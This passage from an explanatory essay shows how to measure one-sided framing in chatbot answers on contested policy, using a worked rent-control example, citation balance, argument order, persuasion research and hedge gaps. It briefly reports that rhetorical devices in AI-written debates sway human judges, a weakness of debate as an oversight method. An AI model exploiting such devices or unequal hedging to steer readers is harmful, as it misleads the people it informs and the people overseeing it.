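If 80 percent of the labels on each side are correct, a 60/40 split looks like 56/44, and the index falls from 0.20 to 0.12. In general, with accuracy p on both sides, the observed index is the true index multiplied by 2p − 1. This factor is 0.6 at 80 percent accuracy and zero at 50 percent, where the labels are random. If we know the accuracy, we can divide the observed index by this factor to recover the true one, but only as an average over many sentences. We also need to measure the accuracy on this kind of text, not on tweets.

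This calculation is pessimistic about the best models, since GPT-5.6 rarely confused the two sides. If the program instead mislabels 20 percent of each side's sentences as neutral, side B keeps 48 sentences for every 32 of side A's, which is still 60/40. Such errors don't change the split as long as they affect the same share of each side's sentences.

Labeling errors that affect one side more than the other can make balanced answers look slanted. Suppose a set of answers has 50 sentences on each side. If the program misses 30 percent of side A's sentences but only 10 percent of side B's, it counts 35 against 45, which gives an index of 0.13. More data won't fix this, because the error always favors the same side. A single accuracy figure therefore isn't enough, and anyone who uses these labels should check a sample by hand for each side separately.

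When only one short answer is measured, a single label can decide the result. Sentence 7, about exemptions for new buildings, doesn't mention rent control, so a program that reads it alone could well label it neutral. Each side would then have 30 words, and the measured slant would disappear. If the program labels sentence 7 correctly but assigns sentence 6 to side B because of the word "harms", the count becomes 18 words for side A and 54 for side B, and the index rises to 0.50, three times its true value. Both mistakes are less likely if the program sees the whole answer and a description of both sides.

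### Comparing a summary with its sources

When a model summarises documents whose viewpoints we know, we can compare the mix of viewpoints in the summary with the mix in the sources. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, did this with 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old. They used 742 articles about 181 news events, and each event had coverage from left, centre and right publishers, as rated by AllSides.

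The researchers measured viewpoint shares in two ways. In the first, a program labels each sentence of the summary left, centre or right, and the researchers subtract the smallest share from the largest to get what we can call the gap. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the summary's mix of viewpoints and the sources' mix. This is the least work needed to turn one mix into the other, where work is the share moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves.

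In one of their examples, the sources cover the legal troubles of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, and the possibility of presidential pardons. The sources are split 33/33/33 between left, centre and right, but the summary is split 11/33/56. To get the distance, we compare running totals from left to right. The sources reach 33 percent after the left and 67 percent after the centre, while the summary reaches 11 and 44 percent. The differences are 22 and 23 points, which add up to 0.45, or 0.44 with exact fractions. This is equivalent to moving about 22 percent of the text two steps, from the left to the right.

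The summary was also slightly calmer than its sources. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38 to 44 percent, as a furious quotation from Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani became a statement that he criticised the judge's decision. A reader would probably have found the summary more even-handed in tone than the articles, even though more than half of it was devoted to one side.

The gap in this example is also 0.45 (56 percent minus 11 percent). When the sources are evenly split, the gap and the Wasserstein distance agree as long as the centre's share of the summary lies between the left's and the right's. They disagree when the centre gets the smallest share. On evenly balanced sources, Qwen2.5 3B's summaries averaged 48 percent left, 4 percent centre and 48 percent right. The gap between those averages is 0.44, but the Wasserstein distance from an even split is only about 0.29, because the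 centre's missing share moved only one step, to the left and right. A signed index that compared only left and right would be close to zero and would not reflect the loss of the centre.

Huang and colleagues found that the models' average gaps ranged from 0.48 to 0.61, and their average distances from the sources from 0.41 to 0.59. The largest models weren't the fairest, and Llama-3 70B had the biggest gap. Qwen2.5 72B had one of the smallest gaps but the greatest distance from its sources, so its ranking depends on whether we want equal shares or shares that match the input. When the sources were balanced, the centre got between 4 and 22 percent of the summary, and ten of the 13 models gave more to the right than to the left.

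The researchers also tried telling the models to be fair. Step-by-step instructions to identify several viewpoints and represent them proportionally improved the split between viewpoints most consistently. But under fairness instructions, summaries from all three model families mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the sources.

The researchers calculated the distance by giving the whole summary to a classifier and treating its confidence in each label as that viewpoint's share. But the classifier can be 56 percent confident that a text leans right without 56 percent of the text leaning right. The shortage of centrist text in all 13 models could also arise because the classifier rarely chose "centre". Running the same classifier on the source articles would help to show how much of the pattern comes from the models. The source labels also describe publishers rather than individual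 articles, and a left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral report.

### Cited documents and key points

Another approach uses the summary's citations instead of labelling its sentences. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) gave models about ten documents on a yes-or-no question such as "Is law school worth it?" They already knew which documents supported "yes" and which supported "no", and the model had to cite its sources after each sentence. Their coverage measure is the percentage of documents the summary cites. Their balance measure compares the yes/no split among the cited documents with an even split, and also with the split among all the documents supplied. The first comparison tests for equal treatment, and the second for treatment in proportion to the sources.

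They measure the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all sides, where p is a side's share and q is the share it should have. Zero means a perfect match. Using natural logarithms and an even split as the target, our 42/58 word split scores 0.014, a 25/75 split scores 0.13, and a text that cites only one side scores 0.69. The score stays near zero for small imbalances and rises quickly as they grow. Like the Wasserstein distance, it has no sign, so it shows that a summary is uneven but not which side it favours.

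Balepur and colleagues compared several ways of using GPT-4 on questions from a debate website. When GPT-4 got all the documents in one prompt and wrote three paragraphs, it cited 59 percent of them. Its divergence from an even split was 0.21 over the whole summary but 0.43 within paragraphs. The researchers' system, MoDS, queries each document separately, collects the "yes" and "no" points in an outline, and writes the summary from the outline. It cited 87 percent of the documents, with a divergence of 0.07 overall and 0.13 within paragraphs.

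A summary can therefore be balanced overall but lopsided in each part, for instance if the paragraph on cost cites only critics and the one on jobs cites only supporters. Some of the measured imbalance arises because paragraphs cite few documents. A paragraph that cites three can't split them evenly, and its best split, two against one, scores 0.06. MoDS cites about twice as many documents per paragraph as GPT-4 with a single prompt, which makes an even split easier to reach. But this doesn't seem to fully explain MoDS's better scores, because readers also rated its paragraphs as more balanced, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.8 for GPT-4.

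Counting citations can also mislead, because a summary may cite a document that supports "yes" only for a point it concedes to the other side. If sentence 6 cited a tenant group's report, the citation would count for rent control even though the sentence grants that there are harms to limit. A citation also counts the same whether the summary describes the document in five words or fifty.

To detect what a text leaves out, we need a list of what it could have contained. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had people mark the most important passages in political articles, then used a language model to turn those passages into key points. Coverage is the share of the sources' key points that the summary includes. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's key points that the sources support.

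An example from Ri and colleagues lists three criticisms of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. A poor summary includes two of them, turns the third into praise and adds a point from the other side. Its coverage is 2/3 because it includes two of the three criticisms, and its faithfulness is 2/4 because two of its four points match the list. Ri and colleagues apply these measures to summaries of one political perspective, but we could calculate coverage for each side of a two-sided answer and compare the results. Suppose housing researchers listed five main points for each side of the rent-control debate, and our answer included two of side A's and four of side B's. Coverage would be 40 percent for side A and 80 percent for side B. Agreeing on the lists is difficult, since adding minor points that the answer omits would lower a side's coverage.

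Automatic scoring works only moderately well. The researchers built 370 summaries with known coverage and faithfulness, then checked how well automatic scores matched those values. For coverage, a language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE, an older measure based on shared words. But ROUGE picked the better of two summaries 78 percent of the time, and the language model 74 percent. For faithfulness, the language model had the highest correlation but picked the better summary only 54 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

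### Long but weak arguments

All these measures give every word, citation or key point the same weight. We can balance the rent-control answer by adding one sentence to side A: "They also like that tenants can keep using the same local café." Its 12 words bring each side to 42 words and four arguments, and side A now has more sentences. But the addition weakens the case for rent control. An undecided reader might conclude that its supporters have run out of serious arguments.

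A side can also make a stronger case in fewer words. "Economists have found that it reduces the supply of rental housing" is only 11 words long, but for many readers it would outweigh everything side A says. A strong argument often needs less explanation than a weak one, so a side that gets less space hasn't necessarily been neglected. Sometimes the extra words even help the other side, as when sentence 6, the longest on side A, mentions "harms".

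Huang and colleagues accept a similar limit. They describe an even distribution as necessary for fairness but not sufficient, and recommend using their measures to screen large numbers of texts, with people examining some of them more closely. An even distribution isn't necessary where the evidence is lopsided, but screening is a sensible use of the measures. A large and repeated difference in space is a good reason to read the answers, and the café sentence shows why someone should also read a few answers that divide the space evenly.

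## Which side comes first and which gets the last word

An answer can give each side the same number of words and still favour one through the order in which it presents them. Order involves three separate things: which side comes first, which comes last, and which side's final point goes unanswered. "The last word" can mean either coming last or going unanswered, but one can happen without the other.

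The rent-control answer presents side A first and side B last, and it leaves side B's reply to the tenant groups in sentence 7 unanswered.

Small edits change one of these without changing the others.

| Version of the answer | Comes first | Speaks last | Has an unanswered rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | A | B | B |
| Sentences 2 and 3 moved to after sentence 7 | B | A | B |
| Sentences 6 and 7 removed | A | B | Neither |

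In the second version, side A closes with the point that tenants stay in their homes. That doesn't answer the point about exemptions for new buildings, so side B's rebuttal stands even though side A speaks last. In the third version, side B speaks last but hasn't rebutted anything.

### How a reply can restore an earlier argument

Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and computer science that studies which arguments a rational person can accept when some arguments attack others. Its best-known theory comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which starts from the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. Dung represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which others. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments S if S defends it by attacking every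 argument that attacks it.

Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A says their governments can't negotiate because B's government doesn't recognise A's. B replies that A's government doesn't recognise B's either. A then says that B's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it.

To find which arguments survive, we start with those that nothing attacks, which here is only the remark about terrorism. It defeats the second speaker's reply, which was the only attack on the opening argument, so the opening argument becomes acceptable again. The first speaker ends up with two surviving arguments and the second with none.

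In the rent-control answer, sentence 6 attacks sentences 4 and 5, and sentence 7 attacks sentence 6. Nothing attacks sentences 2, 3 and 7, so they survive. Sentence 7 defeats sentence 6, which restores sentences 4 and 5. Side A therefore loses its only reply, and all of side B's sentences survive.

This affects how we should count unanswered points. If we count only sentences with no reply, side A has two (2 and 3) and side B has one (7), so the answer seems to favour rent control. If we also count sentences whose attackers have been defeated, side A still has two but side B has three. The signed index (B − A)/(B + A) rises from −0.33 to 0.20.

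The count also depends on what we treat as an attack. Sentences 4 and 5 don't contradict the claim that rent control helps tenants stay in their homes, but someone could still treat them as attacks on sentences 2 and 3 because they are reasons against the same policy. Side A would then have no surviving points, and the index would be 1.

Someone could also object that sentence 7 is only about supply, so sentence 6 still stands as a reply about maintenance and misdirected benefits. On that reading, side A has three surviving points (2, 3 and the rest of 6) and side B has two (4 and 7), for an index of −0.20. Few readers would read that carefully, since "however" makes sentence 7 look like a reply to all of sentence 6. A sensible rule is to count a reply only if it disputes the truth or relevance of a particular point. Researchers need to settle the rule and decide how finely to split sentences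 before they see the results.

Dung's theory ignores how strong an argument is. The remark about terrorism wins without any evidence because nobody replies to it. This is partly an advantage for measuring slant, because two people who disagree about rent control can still agree on which sentences get a reply. But the count can't show whether a missing reply is unfair. If tenant groups have a serious reply to sentence 7, leaving it out favours side B. Side B deserves the last word under proportional treatment if they have no such reply.

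### Scoring order across many answers

The simplest measure of order is the share of answers in which a side comes first, minus one half. The same calculation works for coming last. If side B comes first in 60 of 200 answers and last in 130, it scores −0.20 for first and 0.15 for last. A single answer can only score 0.5 or −0.5, so these measures are useful only across many answers. With three sides, we subtract a third instead of a half.

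The two scores often contain the same information. If every answer gives each side one block of text, the side that doesn't come first comes last, so a score of −0.20 for coming first always goes with a score of 0.20 for coming last. Only answers that go back and forth can give one side both positions, for example by opening with supporters, turning to critics and then giving the supporters' reply.

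Position scores are also fragile, because each depends on the label of a single sentence. If a program mislabels sentence 7 as neutral, sentence 6 becomes the last sentence with a side, and the answer is counted as ending with side A. But mistakes in the middle of an answer don't affect these scores, so a researcher can check the labels that matter by hand fairly quickly.

### Telling a habit from a political lean

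A model that always opens with a proposal's supporters can appear to have a political lean when it has none. Suppose 80 of 100 test questions are about proposals from the left, such as rent control, and 20 are about proposals from the right. The left will come first in 80 answers and get a score of 0.30, even though the model treats proposals from both sides the same way.

More generally, let q be the share of questions about the left's proposals and s the share of answers in which the model puts supporters first, whoever made the proposal. The left's score for coming first is then

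2(q − ½)(s − ½).

This is zero if either q or s is one half. Researchers can't control s, but they can choose the questions, so they should take half from each camp.

Balanced questions also let us measure the habit and the lean separately. Suppose the model puts supporters first on 90 percent of the left's proposals and 70 percent of the right's. Supporters then come first 80 percent of the time on average, so the habit is 0.30, the distance above one half. The left comes first in 90 percent of answers about its own proposals and 30 percent of answers about the right's. That averages to 60 percent, so the lean is 0.10.

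Including equal numbers of proposals from the left and the right isn't enough, because the two sets may differ in other ways. If the left's proposals are mostly new rules and the right's are mostly repeals, a model that always begins with the case for having a rule will put the left first most of the time. The set should therefore include some rules the right wants and some the left wants to repeal.

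Researchers should also ask each question in reversed form, such as "Should cities adopt rent control?" and "Should cities reject rent control?", so that the side that answers yes to one answers no to the other. "Reject" is better than "abolish" because a city can only abolish rent control it already has, and taking protection away from current tenants raises different arguments.

Reversing the question doesn't solve the problem on its own. The table shows which camp comes first under three simple habits. It adds school vouchers, a policy that US conservatives tend to favour and that lets families spend public money on private schooling.

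| What the model opens with | Adopt rent control? | Reject rent control? | Adopt school vouchers? | Reject school vouchers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side that answers yes | Left | Right | Right | Left |
| Supporters of the policy named | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| The left | Left | Left | Left | Left |

A test with only the two rent-control questions couldn't distinguish the second habit from the third, and one with only the two "adopt" questions couldn't distinguish the first from the second. With all four questions, only a model that always opens with the left gets a nonzero score.

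Phan and colleagues similarly balance their benchmark by camp, pairing 50 subjects associated with the left, such as gun control, with 50 associated with the right, such as Second Amendment rights. But their prompts ask for text that takes one side, such as an argument that gun control is good, so the results don't show which side a model puts first when it presents both.

### Order inside a sentence

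Order can also matter within a single sentence. In an example from Phan and colleagues, "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" stresses the controversy. Swapping the two points, as in "While his speech included several controversial claims, it was received well," stresses the good reception instead.

The two versions differ in both order and grammar. The half that begins with "while" is a concession, and the other half is the main statement. In these examples the main statement also comes last, so order and grammar both emphasise it. In "The speech was received well, although it included several controversial claims", the main statement is favourable but the controversy comes last, so it's hard to say what impression the sentence leaves. Sentences with "but" are easier to judge, since the point after "but" usually gets the emphasis.

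The list that Phan and colleagues give their AI judges includes two related techniques. "Undercutting by conjunction" means making a point and then immediately weakening it with a word such as "but" or "however", which favours the point that follows. "Structural placement" means burying a point in the middle of a sentence, paragraph or section. Sentence 6 of our answer arguably shows both, because it sits between two stretches of side B's case and is followed immediately by "however". These are sensible instructions for a judge, but they don't show how readers react.

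The effect is easy to reproduce with rent control:

- Although rent control helps some tenants stay in their homes, it reduces the supply of rental housing.
- Although rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, it helps some tenants stay in their homes.

Each side gets the same words in both versions, so the measures of space give both versions the same score. We can measure this kind of slant by collecting the sentences that concede a point to one side and make a point for the other, then subtracting one half from the share in which side B has the main statement. Here too, we need to balance the questions by camp and ask them in reversed form, because a model's answers may habitually put a proposal's benefits in the concession and its costs in the main statement.

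Sentence 8, the closing line, says only that the right choice depends on local conditions. If it instead said, "While rent control protects some tenants, cities should consider its long-term costs," the answer would still recommend nothing, and many readers would still call it balanced, but they would finish it thinking about the costs.

### When readers favour the first or the last message

Psychologists call it a primacy effect when the first message has more influence and a recency effect when the last one does. They have found both, depending on the conditions.

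A classic experiment by Miller and Campbell (1959) used edited transcripts from a court case about damages for a defective vaporizer, with all the plaintiff's material in one long block and all the defendant's in another. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes three of the results. When people got both blocks together and judged immediately, order had no effect. When they judged a week after getting both blocks together, the side that came first did better. When a week passed between the blocks and people judged right after the second, the side that came last did better, and people remembered much more of what they had heard most recently.

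A chatbot normally presents both sides together. If these results carry over, the order won't affect someone who decides straight away, but someone who reads about rent control a week before voting on it may lean towards side A, which came first. It is very uncertain whether they do carry over, because the experiment used long blocks of testimony, while our answer takes half a minute to read.

The effect of order may also depend on how carefully people think about the arguments. In two experiments reported in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) varied the order of two opposing messages and how personally relevant the topic was. The first message had more influence on people's final judgement when conditions encouraged careful thought, and the second had more influence when they didn't. Haugtvedt and Wegener argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed.

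So one answer could push different readers in opposite directions. A tenant facing a rent increase might read our example closely and be swayed more by side A, while a homeowner who skims it might be swayed more by side B. The average across all readers could then show no effect even though the order influenced many of them.

*Sequential information processing in persuasion* (Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2022) offers a theory of how early information can gain influence. People draw inferences from what they read first, and because these inferences are hard to change, they tend to interpret later information to fit them. For example, a reader who has just learned that rent control keeps families in their homes might see a fall in housing supply as an acceptable side effect. If the later information can't be made to fit, the contrast may instead push people in the opposite direction.

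More recent experiments suggest that order may do little when people read two messages in a row. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 supporters of homeopathy. Participants read about individual studies that supported homeopathy and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. Some read about the studies first, and others read about the consensus first.

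In the first two experiments, participants also rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text. Those who read the supportive studies first were about 15 percentage points more likely to say at the end that homeopathy doesn't work. This is probably because people who have just called a field of research trustworthy find it awkward to dismiss its overall conclusion.

The third experiment tested this by leaving out the ratings for some participants. With the ratings, the difference between the two orders was 18 points. Without them, it was about 3 points in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. People don't normally stop halfway through a chatbot's answer to rate anything, so their situation is closer to the version with no clear order effect. A long conversation may be different, because a user who replies "that makes sense" after hearing one side has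 made a small commitment before hearing the other.

### Why unanswered points probably matter more

The evidence about unanswered points is more consistent. It comes from research on two-sided messages, which in this field means messages that argue for one side but mention the other side's arguments. These messages are called refutational if they answer those arguments and non-refutational if they don't.

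Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, messages that raised the other side's points and answered them (refutational messages) were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised those points without answering them (non-refutational messages) were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible.

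Our rent-control answer is structured like a refutational message for side B, because it mentions the tenant groups' best defence and then rebuts it. O'Keefe's results suggest that an opponent of rent control might do better with this answer than with an openly one-sided speech. The comparison isn't exact, because O'Keefe's messages openly argued for a position. An advocate who brings up the other side may gain credibility by seeming unusually honest, whereas people already expect a chatbot to mention both sides. But readers probably give a point less weight after seeing it refuted, whoever refutes it.

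The order of the sides is unlikely to have a large effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to present one side or two. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, so the choice accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in how persuaded people were. The results also varied so much that a new study of the same choice could easily find the opposite effect. This is a reason not to give much weight to the structure of a single answer, though a small effect could still matter if millions of people read answers with the same structure.

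### Experiments with AI-written text

The largest relevant experiment with AI-written text tested where a summary appears on the page, not the order of the sides within it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed 12 results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four groups of about 400 people each also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from these results. The summary covered only the benefits or only the harms, and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. A fifth group saw no summary.

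Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a benefits summary had attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and those who saw a harms summary had attitudes 0.40 points less favourable. Each difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries added no information to the search results, so the differences came from selecting and repeating one side of a balanced page.

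Placement had a smaller effect. A harms summary lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. A benefits summary raised them by 0.15 points more at the top, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Placement also didn't clearly affect what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Participants who knew less about a topic were more easily swayed by a benefits summary, which is worrying because people often turn to a search engine or chatbot when they don't know much.

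Xu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether side A gains from coming first in a two-sided answer, because each summary presented only one side. Some of the top position's advantage might also come from people not scrolling or reading as far as the middle. That is much less of a problem in an eight-sentence answer, though it could matter in one several screens long.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closer, because their readers saw two opposing cases. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. Rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of order, because it used only four stories and the same side spoke first in every version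 of a story. Any advantage for the first speaker could therefore come from having the easier case.

A better experiment would take ordinary chatbot answers, randomly swap the order of the sides, and ask readers for their views immediately and a week later. It should also add or remove the final rebuttal independently of the order, to separate the effect of coming last from the effect of going unanswered. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Until someone does, it's safer to report how often each side comes first or last than to claim that coming first or last helps a side.

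Replacing human readers with AI models wouldn't solve the problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed AI judges' verdicts in 11 to 58 percent of trials.

### Which source the model reads first

The order in which a model receives its sources can influence its answer. Chatbots often search the web and summarise what they find. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of the input documents affects the summary.

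Ma collected 120 news articles about abortion and sorted them by hand into those that supported abortion rights, opposed them or were neutral. Ma then grouped the articles into 40 sets of three, with one of each kind and similar lengths within each set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, summarised every set in all six possible orders, producing 240 summaries. Ma prompted it to write a neutral overview that "fairly represents all sides".

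Ma then compared each summary with its three source articles. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, summaries were closer to whichever article came first. Moving an article from second to first place raised its score by 0.038 if it supported abortion rights, 0.027 if it was neutral and 0.024 if it opposed them. Scores for second and third place didn't differ significantly. The lack of an advantage for third place is a little surprising, because earlier research that Ma summarises found that models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long input.

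The evidence for a lean towards the first article is weaker than the title suggests. Position explained only about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in BERTScore. Two other measures, which tested for shared sequences of words and for whether the articles supported the summary's claims, showed no significant effect after Ma corrected for running several tests. A higher similarity score also doesn't mean the summary took the article's side. A summary could resemble an article because both cover the same court ruling, yet give the other side the better arguments.

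Still, the effect may change how a summary treats different groups. Ma cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets favoured whichever dialect group came first in the input. If the same holds for political sources, a chatbot could lean towards side A one day because a search engine ranked a tenant group's page first, and towards side B the next because the ranking had changed.

A test of a model that summarises sources should therefore supply them in every possible order, as Ma did, or in random order if there are too many orders to test. Averaging the results removes the effect of input position. Any remaining difference between the sides could come from the model or from the articles, since one side's articles may be easier to summarise. Ma's similarity scores don't show which side a summary presents first or last. Someone would have to read the 240 summaries, or label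 their sentences, to find out whether the article supplied first also tends to be summarised first.

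## Unequal hedging

Unequal hedging is harder to notice than the order of the sides, because it depends on small words such as "may" and "claim". All three of side A's sentences about rent control contain such words, while side B's contain almost none. A reader could finish the answer thinking that the benefits are speculative and the harms are established.

### How wording changes the certainty of a claim

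A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. The most familiar hedges are modal verbs such as "may", "might" and "could", and adverbs such as "perhaps" and "probably". "Some" is slightly different because it narrows the claim itself, and a writer can be completely confident that rent control helps some tenants.

A writer who attributes a claim, as in "Supporters say it slows displacement", commits only to the fact that supporters say so. But attribution can strengthen a claim if the source sounds authoritative. Phan and colleagues list vague phrases such as "experts agree" among the techniques that favour the opinion they introduce, and "economists have found" has much the same effect.

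The verb also matters. "Say" and "state" are usually neutral, while "claim" suggests that the statement may be false. Verbs such as "realise" and "reveal", which linguists call factive, presuppose that the statement is true. A quick test is to add a denial. "Tenant groups claim that good design limits the harm, but it doesn't" is a normal sentence, while "Economists have found that rent control reduces supply, but it doesn't" sounds like a contradiction. So sentence 4 commits the writer to the claim even though it names a source.

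### What Wikipedia's editors corrected

*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) distinguishes epistemological bias, which affects how certain a claim seems, from framing bias. Framing bias comes from subjective or one-sided words, such as "McMansions" for large houses.

The researchers took their examples from Wikipedia, which has a policy of neutrality and keeps every past version of its articles. They compared successive versions of 7,464 articles that had been in a neutrality dispute, and kept edits of five words or fewer whose comment mentioned the neutrality policy. This gave them 16,819 pairs of wordings from before and after an editor tried to remove bias. In one pair, "Kuypers claimed" became "Kuypers stated".

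In a sample of 100 encyclopedia edits, 43 concerned certainty and 57 concerned framing. Only four of the 43 involved hedges such as "may". Eleven involved verbs such as "claim", three involved factive verbs, and 25 involved words that imply a further claim, as "murder" implies that a killing was unlawful. A test that counted only "may" and "perhaps" would have missed most of what these editors corrected. The sample is small, however, and chatbots probably hedge more than encyclopedias do.

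Some corrections removed factive verbs and others added them. One editor changed "pointed out" to "said" in an article about a conspiracy theory, and another inserted "points out" before the statement that slavery was a horrible and cruel practice. Recasens and colleagues conclude that a factive verb is unbiased when reliable sources generally accept the claim, and biased when only one viewpoint does, so a word alone is never enough to show slant.

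People are bad at spotting these words. The researchers showed online workers 230 sentences, each with one word that an editor had replaced or deleted for neutrality, and asked them to find it. Individual workers were right 30 percent of the time. The most popular choice among ten workers was right for 37 percent of the sentences, and the researchers' program was right for 34 percent. The workers had an advantage over someone reading a chatbot's answer, because they knew that every sentence was biased.

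### Detecting hedges automatically

The simplest way to detect hedging is with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one with 12 entries, including "may", "could", "seem", "perhaps", "likely" and "unclear". It doesn't count a match if a word such as "not" comes shortly before it. A word list is easy to run, and everyone who uses the same list on the same text gets the same count.

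This list was built for models' explanations of moral judgements, and using it on housing policy would produce several errors. It would miss sentence 6 because it doesn't include "claim", and it would miss "it is not clear whether" because it includes only "unclear". It would also count two plain statements as hedged: "landlords may raise the rent once a year", which states a permission, and "tenants were more likely to stay", which reports a measured difference.

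A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have already labelled. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) wanted to know whether supporters and opponents of genetically modified crops hedge differently, a question close to ours about rent control. They did not get as far as comparing the two sides. Their classifier had an F1 score of 88 on biology papers like those it had learned from, but only 60 on a mixture of abstracts and newspaper articles about modified crops.

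The classifier's errors also depended on sentence length. The sentences it wrongly marked as uncertain averaged 35 words, and the uncertain sentences it missed averaged 22. If one side of an answer has longer sentences, as side B does in ours, a classifier like this could mark false hedges on that side and make the hedging look more even than it is. The human labels were also imperfect. For example, two annotators disagreed about whether "more than threefold" was a hedge.

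Language models are much better at this. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extract hedges from model answers and checked 300 samples by hand. It found every hedge, and 97 percent of what it marked was correct. But the models that wrote the answers had been told to be brief and to use at most one hedge per sentence. Sentence 2 has "supporters say", "may" and "some", and a detector also has to decide whose doubt each one expresses. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that hedge detection still depends heavily on the type of text, so a good score on short factual answers may not carry over to other text. A language model also needs a good definition of a hedge, because it will apply a bad one just as consistently.

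### The hedge gap

The hedge gap is the share of side A's claims that contain a hedge minus the share of side B's that do. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive gap means side A's claims are hedged more often. If we treat each sentence as one claim and count the word "claim" as a hedge, the gap in our answer is 3/3 − 0/3 = 1.

Other reasonable definitions give lower values.

| What counts as a hedge | Side A | Side B | Gap |
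|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "may" and "could" | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0.67 |
| Those words and doubting verbs such as "claim" | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1 |
| Those words and any attribution | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Those words, any attribution and "rarely" | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 |

Sentence 6 causes the difference between the first two rows. The only other possible hedge in it is "can", which here describes what good design is able to do. In the third row, "economists have found" counts as a hedge. That seems wrong for this sentence, but the rule isn't absurd. Choi and colleagues followed the guidelines of a 2010 competition in hedge detection, which treated "some people claim" as uncertain because it doesn't identify the source, and sentence 4 doesn't name any economists. The fourth row adds sentence 7, where "rarely" implies that exemptions have sometimes worked.

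The second definition fits our purpose best because it counts the devices that lower the writer's commitment and leaves out those that raise it. All four gaps are positive, so only their size is in doubt. Hedge gaps from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same definition.

A positive gap favours side B only if readers trust flat statements more than hedged ones, and they may not always do so. Choi and colleagues began from the idea that hedging is typical of scientific writing, in which case a hedged side might sound more careful. In their own small sample, however, hedges were more common in newspaper sentences (28 percent) than in sentences from scientific abstracts (20 percent), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In our answer, side B has the economists as well as the flat statements, so side A is unlikely to come across as more scientific.

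Phan and colleagues call it "particularly diagnostic" of covert bias when an answer hedges inconvenient facts heavily but states convenient ones flatly. However, their AI judge combines 38 techniques into a single three-point score, so their results don't include a hedge gap for any model.

### Whether the hedges are deserved

The best defence of our answer is that side A's claims need their hedges because the evidence for them is weaker, and we can check whether it is.

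In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) studied a law, narrowly approved by San Francisco voters in 1994, that extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Similar buildings built from 1980 onwards stayed exempt. The researchers compared tenants who were living in the two kinds of building when the law changed.

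Five to ten years later, 18 percent of the tenants in exempt buildings still had the same address. The figure was 3.5 percentage points higher for tenants who had gained rent control, an increase of about 19 percent. They were also 4.5 points more likely to still live in San Francisco. Landlords converted newly controlled buildings into owner-occupied flats or redeveloped them, and the number of renters living in those buildings fell by 15 percentage points relative to the 1994 level.

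The same study therefore supports sentences 2 and 3 on side A and sentence 4 on side B. Diamond and colleagues state both results without hedging. They use "likely" only for a further claim, that the lost rental housing drove up rents across the city. In the working-paper version, they state without hedging that the loss caused a 5.1 percent rise. Copying its sources' hedges is a sensible rule for a chatbot, but how much it hedges can then depend on which draft it reads.

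Our answer hedges only the findings about tenants. "Some" is fair, since rent control changed the outcome for only a few tenants in every hundred. "May" and "could" are hard to justify when "reduces the supply" has no hedge. If anything, the supply claim goes further beyond the study than the tenant claim does, because the 15-point fall was in the affected buildings, not across the city's rental stock.

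One study of one city isn't conclusive, but a wider count of the research supports the same conclusion. *Rent Control* (Kholodilin, 2024), a paper for a British free-market think tank, tallied the results of studies going back to the 1960s.

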